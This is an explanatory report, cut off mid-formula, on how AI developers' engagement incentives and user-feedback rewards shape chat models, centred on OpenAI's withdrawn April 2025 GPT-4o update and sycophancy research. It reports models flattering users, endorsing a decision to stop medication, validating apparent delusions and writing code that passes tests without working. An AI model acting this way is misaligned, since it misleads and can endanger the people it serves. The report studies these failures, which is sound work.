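# How an AI developer's internal incentives shape the way its models behave

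## How a company's goals can reach a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these models and offer them to the public as chat assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Like other firms, these developers want users, revenue and good test results, and they reward staff for getting them. The model does not receive these rewards, so a company's goals can affect how its model talks to people only through what employees do to the model or the product around it.

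Several habits of chat models have led people to suspect that a company's goals can reach its models' behaviour. The best known is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or yielding to a user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's interests. Models also prolong conversations, guess confidently when they should admit they don't know, and write code that passes a test without doing its job. A disposition is a tendency like these that a model shows across many situations because of its training.

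### How a developer makes and releases a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three sources of data: the public internet, partner firms, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds text generated by other models. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

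OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system gives each reply a numerical score, called the reward signal, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

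A program can often score a sum or a piece of code by checking the answer, but no program can check whether a reply to a grieving person was good. Developers therefore ask human labellers which of two replies they prefer, and use this preference data to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual method, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices, and the scores then serve as a reward signal. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns whatever preferences the labellers' choices reflect, including any preference for flattery.

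Developers usually train a commercial model on several signals at once. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (its written statement of how its models should act) and whether users like the replies. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

OpenAI then tests the candidate models with fixed sets of questions and safety evaluations, and has experienced staff chat with them, which it calls "vibe checks". For GPT-5.5, in 2026, it also took recent conversations stripped of identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. A candidate that does well goes into an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with everyone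 else's. People then decide whether to launch the model.

### Where a business goal can enter

Most companies say little about how commercial aims figure in this process, but Meta has described it for one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing the breadth and depth of engagement. Meta could not train on engagement directly, because no formula connects a model's weights to the behaviour of a crowd of users. It had to build stand-ins for engagement, so the paper shows nearly every place where a goal of this kind can enter the process.

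A company's goals can reach a model's behaviour through the data. Meta's team could use only a fraction of its traffic, so it set rules for the sample. At least 10% had to be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no single character could supply more than 3%. The team also monitored the mix of short and long conversations, with a view to retaining heavy users.

A company's goals can also reach a model through the labellers and their instructions. Meta's annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. If the instructions had asked which reply was more accurate, the same people would have produced different data from the same pairs, and the reward model trained on it would have been different. Rules about which data to use can also prevent unwanted effects. The team discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model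 would not learn to favour replies just for being long or full of emojis.

A company's goals can also reach a model through the reward signals used in training and the weights given to them. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict what a user would do after a reply, such as carry on chatting within ten minutes or tap a heart. The behavioural data was noisy, and they ended up using only two of the predictors, for continuing the chat and for a thumbs-up, to select examples for fine-tuning. Most of the influence on the model's behaviour came from annotators' rankings. A company can therefore pursue engagement single-mindedly and still put little raw click data into training.

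The choice of which model to launch affects behaviour even when the business goal is not part of any reward signal. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates that differ partly by chance and always releases the one that users return to most. Over many releases, this selects for whatever brings people back. Meta compared each new model with the old one in seven-day A/B tests, and seven of eight new models raised both engagement measures. The tests do not show what in the replies caused the rise, and the cause may be harmless. Over the same project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people may prefer characters that follow their instructions.

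The last route is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. The company can rewrite it in minutes, without any training, to change the model's tone or have it mention a product.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that commercial pressures tend to push all these choices in the same direction. Usage-based prices and retention goals reward smooth, pleasant exchanges. Whether the advice helped the user becomes clear weeks later, if anyone checks, and is hard to turn into a training signal. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how strongly any given company acts on them.

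### An invented example

A company could train a model to flatter users without anyone asking for it, through the weights it gives to a reply's quality and to how much users like it. In an example with invented numbers, a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply that points out the flaw scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user liking. A flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for user liking. The training system gives each reply a weighted average of its two scores.

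| Weight on liking | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 | Flattering |

If liking has a weight of w, the honest reply scores 0.9 − 0.5w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The scores are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, which gives w = 0.375. Below that point, raising w narrows the gap but leaves the honest reply ahead. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 puts the flattering reply ahead, though the change may look minor to the person who makes it.

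Real training is messier, partly because a model can write more than two replies. Suppose a third reply points out the flaw tactfully and scores 0.85 and 0.7. It beats both of the others at weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and flattery overtakes it only above about 0.56. So a reward for being liked does not have to produce flattery. Much depends on whether the model produces the tactful reply during training, and on how well the quality score distinguishes it from the flattering one. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports weights at Meta of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted "Love" reactions.

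### The older theory of incentives

Management scholars and economists described this kind of problem long before chatbots. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave it its best-known name in a 1975 article. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new clerks soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A chatbot developer that counts thumbs-down clicks has a similar problem, since a user who enjoys a wrong answer has no reason to click.

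Kerr's evidence is mostly anecdotal, but his list of causes is useful. Managers like simple, countable standards and overrate work that is easy to see. He also lists hypocrisy, in which the rewarder wants the behaviour it rewards but says otherwise in public. This may be true of a company that says it never meant its model to hold users' attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort t among several tasks at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, with expected values μ(t), and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measured unit. The worker then chooses t to maximise α·μ(t) − C(t). If the cost depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. Their leading example is teachers' pay. Bonuses for test scores may shift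 lessons towards the test and away from curiosity and creative thinking, which can't be measured well enough to reward with bonuses. The employer can reduce this distortion by paying less for the measurable part, and in some cases the best contract is a flat wage even though some of the output can be measured well.

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in the 1970s while writing about the troubled results of a monetary policy system that the British authorities had adopted in 1971 (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). He wrote that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The popular version is broader and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Davies, in *goodhart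 as epistemologist*, explains why the difference matters. A thermostat targets temperature, and temperature remains a good measure. The trouble starts when people target a stand-in for something they cannot observe, as when a developer uses thumbs-up clicks to stand in for helpfulness. Clicks may track helpfulness well when a model hasn't been trained to attract them, and much less well once it has.

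Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side owes in every possible circumstance, and they hold that real contracts are almost never complete. A reward function, the rule that assigns rewards in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee everything, and they do not know how to measure some of what they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to chat models, where a complete contract would need the right score for every possible pair of prompt and reply.

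People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A mover paid by the box will still walk around a vase, but a robot rewarded on the same terms will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the analogy with employment is limited, because a worker arrives with their own interests while an AI system's goal is set by its designer. A reward signal also changes the model itself, whereas pay gives a worker a reason to do the job.

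In their paper, they also suggest that business goals could improve a model's behaviour. Since a narrow reward is bound to miss things, they suggest adding the wider returns to the firm. A photo-tagging system that also lost reward for bad publicity and departing users might have learned to avoid offensive labels. Whether this helps depends on how much of what people value is reflected in the firm's results, and over what period. They note research suggesting that pursuing clicks can damage long-term engagement.

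### Dispositions, system prompts and policies

The same behaviour can come from a model's weights or from its system prompt. A disposition in the weights is present wherever the model is used, while a system prompt affects only the conversations that begin with it, so one way to tell the two apart is to run the model without the prompt. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 and found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Some of the caution that claude.ai users see therefore comes from those instructions.

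OpenAI considers system prompts easy to change but weaker than post-training. When a ChatGPT update proved too flattering in April 2025, the company edited the prompt first and began withdrawing the model the next day. It later used a sycophancy score as one of the reward signals in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the older GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new signal may not account for the whole drop.

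A content policy sets out what a company allows. The company may train a model to follow the policy, or enforce it from outside the model with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect forbidden material. Anthropic sells the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for the public, which has extra safeguards outside the weights against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two score about the same on capability tests except where Fable's classifiers are triggered. In those cases, Anthropic reports that Fable performs like an older model. A behaviour specification, such as the Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, instead describes the dispositions a developer wants, which training may or may not produce.

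### Three questions for every case

A claim that a company's incentives shaped its model depends on three things: what the company was rewarding, what it changed in training or in the product because of that, and whether the model's behaviour changed as a result. People often have evidence about the company's targets and the model's behaviour, and assume the link between them. But a chatbot may flatter users because ordinary labellers liked flattery, even if nobody at the company set a usage target.

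The best guide to what a company rewards is its internal documents, such as its targets, dashboards and the figures executives ask for each week. Public mission statements are a poor guide because, as Kerr argued, organisations often reward something other than what they say they want. Mostly, only the people who made the resulting changes know what they were, so the evidence comes from technical reports, system cards and admissions after something went wrong. An admission deserves weight because it usually goes against the company's interests. But the company still chooses what to disclose, and it may not fully understand what happened. OpenAI, for example, called its explanation of the April 2025 update an "early assessment".

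The most convincing way to establish cause and effect is to train two models identically except for one reward, as Han and colleagues did when they varied only the weight on "Love" reactions. An A/B test of two finished models is weaker evidence about training. It can show that people behave differently with the new version, but if the two versions differ in several ways, it cannot show which difference was responsible. A before-and-after comparison is weaker still, because the users and their questions may have changed too.

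Evidence from lawsuits needs particular care. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, so its allegations are not findings, however specific they sound. An internal email disclosed in the same case can be good evidence of what a company was rewarding, though it may not mean what the plaintiff's lawyers say it means.

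## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. The episode is unusually well documented publicly. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

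### How return visits became a measure of success

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers mostly cared whether their demonstrations impressed people. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 to help develop products that would make money and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, wanted usage data. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley remembers some colleagues objecting and asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, OpenAI treated the rate at which people came back daily or weekly as an important measure.

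Staff outside the product team also saw the usage numbers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes internal dashboards that tracked daily active users. According to the full text, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI also promoted GPT-4o's contribution to those numbers in all-staff meetings and on Slack.

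According to the same article, OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' choices well before April. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed someone two answers and asked which was better, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of the results. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them far more than OpenAI had expected. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was so popular. One person who worked on it recalled anonymously that the effect on daily users was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". The recollection doesn't include a figure, but it fits what Turley said about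 the company's priorities.

### How OpenAI chose HH

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined the promising ones in a single model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, engineers built many candidate models from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, while also working on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and A/B tested those on some users. The winner was a version that employees came to call HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

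Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's second account is milder. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. The difference matters because overruling a few people's vague unease is a smaller failure than overruling specialists who had correctly identified the problem.

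OpenAI says the update had good test results, and it had to decide whether to hold it back purely because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and it later called this "the wrong call". Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times article says who made the decision. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, still listed who made it as an open question.

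Return visits could therefore influence ChatGPT's behaviour through the choice of which candidate to launch, whatever the reward signals in training were. The A/B result is weaker evidence that flattery brought people back. HH differed from the existing model in several ways, and some users may have returned because it was better at coding or remembered more about them.

### The launch and the rollback

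OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about unearned praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Georgetown Law collected reports of more worrying replies, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another, who reported hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. People tend to post their most striking exchanges, so reports like these can't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. But OpenAI accepted the general description, writing that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

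Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, known inside OpenAI as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune during the rollback, also traced the change in tone to a series of updates. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but it kept GG because it did not want to lose the March update's improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery within days but left a milder form in the default model. A later Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper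 To Vima, also described the restored version as sycophantic.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It proposed giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better target than immediate feedback, but it still relies on users to notice when flattery is bad for them.

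OpenAI's second account, on 2 May, was much more technical. HH combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. As in the weighted-reward example in the first section, training favours the reply with the higher total reward. If a second signal scores a flattering reply much higher than an honest one, the flattering reply can come out ahead even though the primary signal scores both as before. Thumbs data could plausibly raise the scores of flattering replies because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

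This would also explain why testing each change separately did not reveal the problem. Each change might reduce the honest reply's lead without eliminating it, so that the flattering reply comes out ahead only when the changes are combined. OpenAI has given a similar explanation, saying that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the balance toward flattery. It has not said what the primary signal was or published any of the weights, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

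Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams that examined what went into HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is consistent with the official account but leaves out the other changes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The thumbs signal cannot fully explain the sycophancy, because GG was sycophantic too. If OpenAI added the signal with HH, as its second account indicates, it can explain only why HH was more sycophantic than GG. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on side-by-side preference data for longer, so that data may explain some of the earlier flattery. It is a little less clear that the signal was new with HH, because OpenAI's first account describes thumbs clicks as something the company already used to teach its models.

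Some of the behaviour users saw that weekend may have come from the system prompt rather than the model's weights. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update's first system prompt had changed the model's behaviour in ways the company did not intend. OpenAI edited the prompt on Sunday night and expected the change to reduce much of the harm quickly. It has not published a comparison of HH with and without the prompt.

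### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI did not require any test for sycophancy before launch, even though its Model Spec instructed models not to be sycophantic. The results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with a weapon. A flattering model mostly harms people who mean no harm and enjoy the conversation, so those tests and A/B tests would be unlikely to detect the problem. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

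The gap is hard to excuse as unforeseeable, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI employees told them that the company was already working on one when HH came out and that its main lesson was to speed up that work. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. As of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, it had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent checks of them.

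### GPT-5 and the return of warmth

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". OpenAI had trained GPT-5 partly against a sycophancy score, and the model was much less sycophantic on the company's own test. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

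Many users found the new model cold, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

OpenAI also continued to train on users' reactions. ChatGPT now had a router, a component that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it continuously trained the router on signals that included how often people preferred a response and measured correctness. The router does not write the answers, so this alone gives little reason to expect flattery. But it shows that OpenAI responded to HH by limiting the influence of user preferences rather than eliminating it.

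In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the reporters what it contained. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared another code orange that spring, about sycophancy, according to the Journal article that Low reprints.

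Also in October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could soon pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had already promised a choice of default personalities before the Code Orange, in its first account of the April update. The memo may have made the work more urgent, but no public document shows that it changed how OpenAI trained a model.

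In December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's progress with Gemini and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues report. Such data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but by their account Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects and could now benefit from using it. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful.

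More broadly, OpenAI answers the charge that it chases usage by saying that it wants "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it pays attention to whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is probably right for most users, since people do go back to a tool that works.

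Counting return visits does not distinguish people who found the answer useful from people who have become dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI had some evidence on this from research in the autumn of 2024, when its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their difficulties, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, counting return visits would make these users look like successes. To tell healthy use from unhealthy use, OpenAI would need a separate measure of how people are doing, and it has not said what that measure is or how much it counts in a launch decision.

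### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had built what people liked about it into newer models. It said users' comments on GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

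The 0.1% figure is a weaker measure of what people preferred than it seems. By then, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% amounted to about 100,000 people by the estimate in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and possibly several hundred thousand according to the report in To Vima. Some users told reporters that the model had helped them through a crisis. Others tried to recreate it through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect to its models directly.

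OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they were removing GPT-4o because the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer alternatives, according to people the Journal interviewed for the article in To Vima. OpenAI's own staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users. The company took more than nine months after the rollback to remove it, while lawsuits over users' suicides and breakdowns accumulated. Business customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages.

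The newer models became warmer but, as far as anyone has shown, not as sycophantic as GPT-4o. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported on the day GPT-4o was retired that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Many of its remaining users found GPT-5.2 cold despite the new controls. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted the tone again with GPT-5.3 Instant, which has fewer unnecessary caveats and, according to OpenAI's release notes, "directly reflects user feedback". A model that adds too few caveats will also please some users at the expense of accuracy, though removing needless ones is different from flattering people.

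The pressure to grow continued. ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### A measurement mistake or a predictable result

OpenAI presents the April update as a failure of measurement. It says it wanted a helpful model but used clicks as a proxy for helpfulness, and had no test that would have exposed the difference. It withdrew the model within days of users' objections, explained the failure in some detail and later trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared its second to a good postmortem of a service outage, though the fault here was in a chatbot's personality. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its best-performing candidate suggests that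 it had not set out to flatter users.

The other reading is that something like HH was bound to appear once OpenAI chose which model to launch based on usage. If flattery makes people slightly more likely to return and no test counts against it, repeated launches will tend to select for it, whether or not anyone wants that. Several people at OpenAI had also foreseen the danger. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, examined how vulnerable people used the company's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

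HH was so blatantly sycophantic that users ridiculed it in public, which made it a commercial problem as well as an ethical one. That commercial pressure makes the speed of the correction weaker evidence of an innocent mistake. GG, which flattered people less conspicuously, stayed in use. This suggests that complaints work best against sycophancy people notice, and that more persuasive sycophancy may never provoke complaints.

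Usage was only one influence on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI restored GG for its maths, science and coding, and in August it replaced GPT-4o, a very popular model, with one that validated people less. It then partly gave in by bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers and adding warmer personalities, but it did not make GPT-4o the default again, as a company guided only by daily user numbers probably would have.

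The two readings are compatible. The missing test explains how HH was released despite its fault, but it could have let through any fault, including a model that was too curt or too cautious. The fault was flattery, probably because OpenAI trained on what users liked and then launched the candidate they returned to most.

The evidence is strongest on what the company was rewarding, one of the three questions that apply to every case. Turley spoke on the record about the rise of return visits, and several other employees gave accounts that agree with his. The model's behaviour also clearly changed, since OpenAI admits it, but the company has never published a sycophancy score for HH or GG that would show by how much.

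The effect of OpenAI's usage goals on the update is only partly known. Four employees say that users of HH were the most likely to return daily, and OpenAI confirms that it launched the update because of good results with trial users. But nobody has shown that engineers added the thumbs signal to raise usage. OpenAI says it wanted to make better use of feedback, and a team with no growth target might have done the same. Internal records could settle this. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

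To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery, someone would have to train HH again without the signal, leave everything else the same, and give both versions the same sycophancy test under the same system prompt. Even complete records of the company's motives would not show how large the contribution was. OpenAI has the data and the training recipe to run this experiment, but no such experiment is public.

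## Whether human ratings teach models to flatter

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update draws on an older explanation of sycophancy, in which people prefer answers that agree with them and RLHF trains the model to give such answers. If that is right, any developer that trains on human ratings will get some flattery, even if it doesn't want it. For the explanation to hold, raters must favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and training on their choices must make the model more likely to agree.

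### The first large test

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy could fall by as much as 27%.

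The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, then looked for a cause in the company's preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, though, as no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful replies.

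Raters can also reward a sycophantic reply because it fools them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one arguing persuasively for the misconception and one explaining the error. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, so neither reply flattered them, and they could not look anything up. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used for Claude 2 made similar errors, scoring the false reply above the full explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

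The evidence that training passes this preference on to models was mixed. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Using Claude 2's reward model this way reduced some kinds of sycophancy. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings could not have been the only source.

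### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. Let x be a message in which the user expresses a false belief, and y a possible reply. A(x, y) is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The reward model gives the reply a score r(x, y), and π_base(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that reply before RLHF. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, as opposed to keeping the model close to its starting point. Ideal training then produces a new model with the probabilities

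π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's probability by a weight, e^(β·r), that grows quickly with its score. The share of replies that endorse the false belief changes by

Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the starting model's agreeing replies tend to have larger weights than its correcting ones. Sycophancy on that message rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. When training is gentle (β is small), the sign depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

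In an example with invented numbers, a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies. Every agreeing reply scores 1.5 and every correcting reply scores 1. With β = 1, the weights are e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 and e^1 ≈ 2.72, and the new share of agreeing replies is

0.3 × 4.48 / (0.3 × 4.48 + 0.7 × 2.72) ≈ 41%

With β = 4, the same half-point advantage raises the share to 76%. If the scores are swapped, training with β = 1 lowers the share to 21%. The effect also depends on the starting share. With β = 1, a model that endorsed the belief 1% of the time would rise to only 1.6%, so training causes little increase in an error the model rarely makes.

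When training is strong, average scores can mislead about which replies will become more common. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3, while every correcting reply scores 0.5. Gentle training favours correction. But with β = 1, the average weight is 2.91 for agreeing replies and 1.65 for correcting ones, so agreement increases as the model learns to write the rare kind of agreeing reply that scores 3.

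The scores come from people's choices, so Shapira and colleagues also asked which choices would produce such an advantage. In the standard kind of reward model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided votes, so a few pairs in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

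The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

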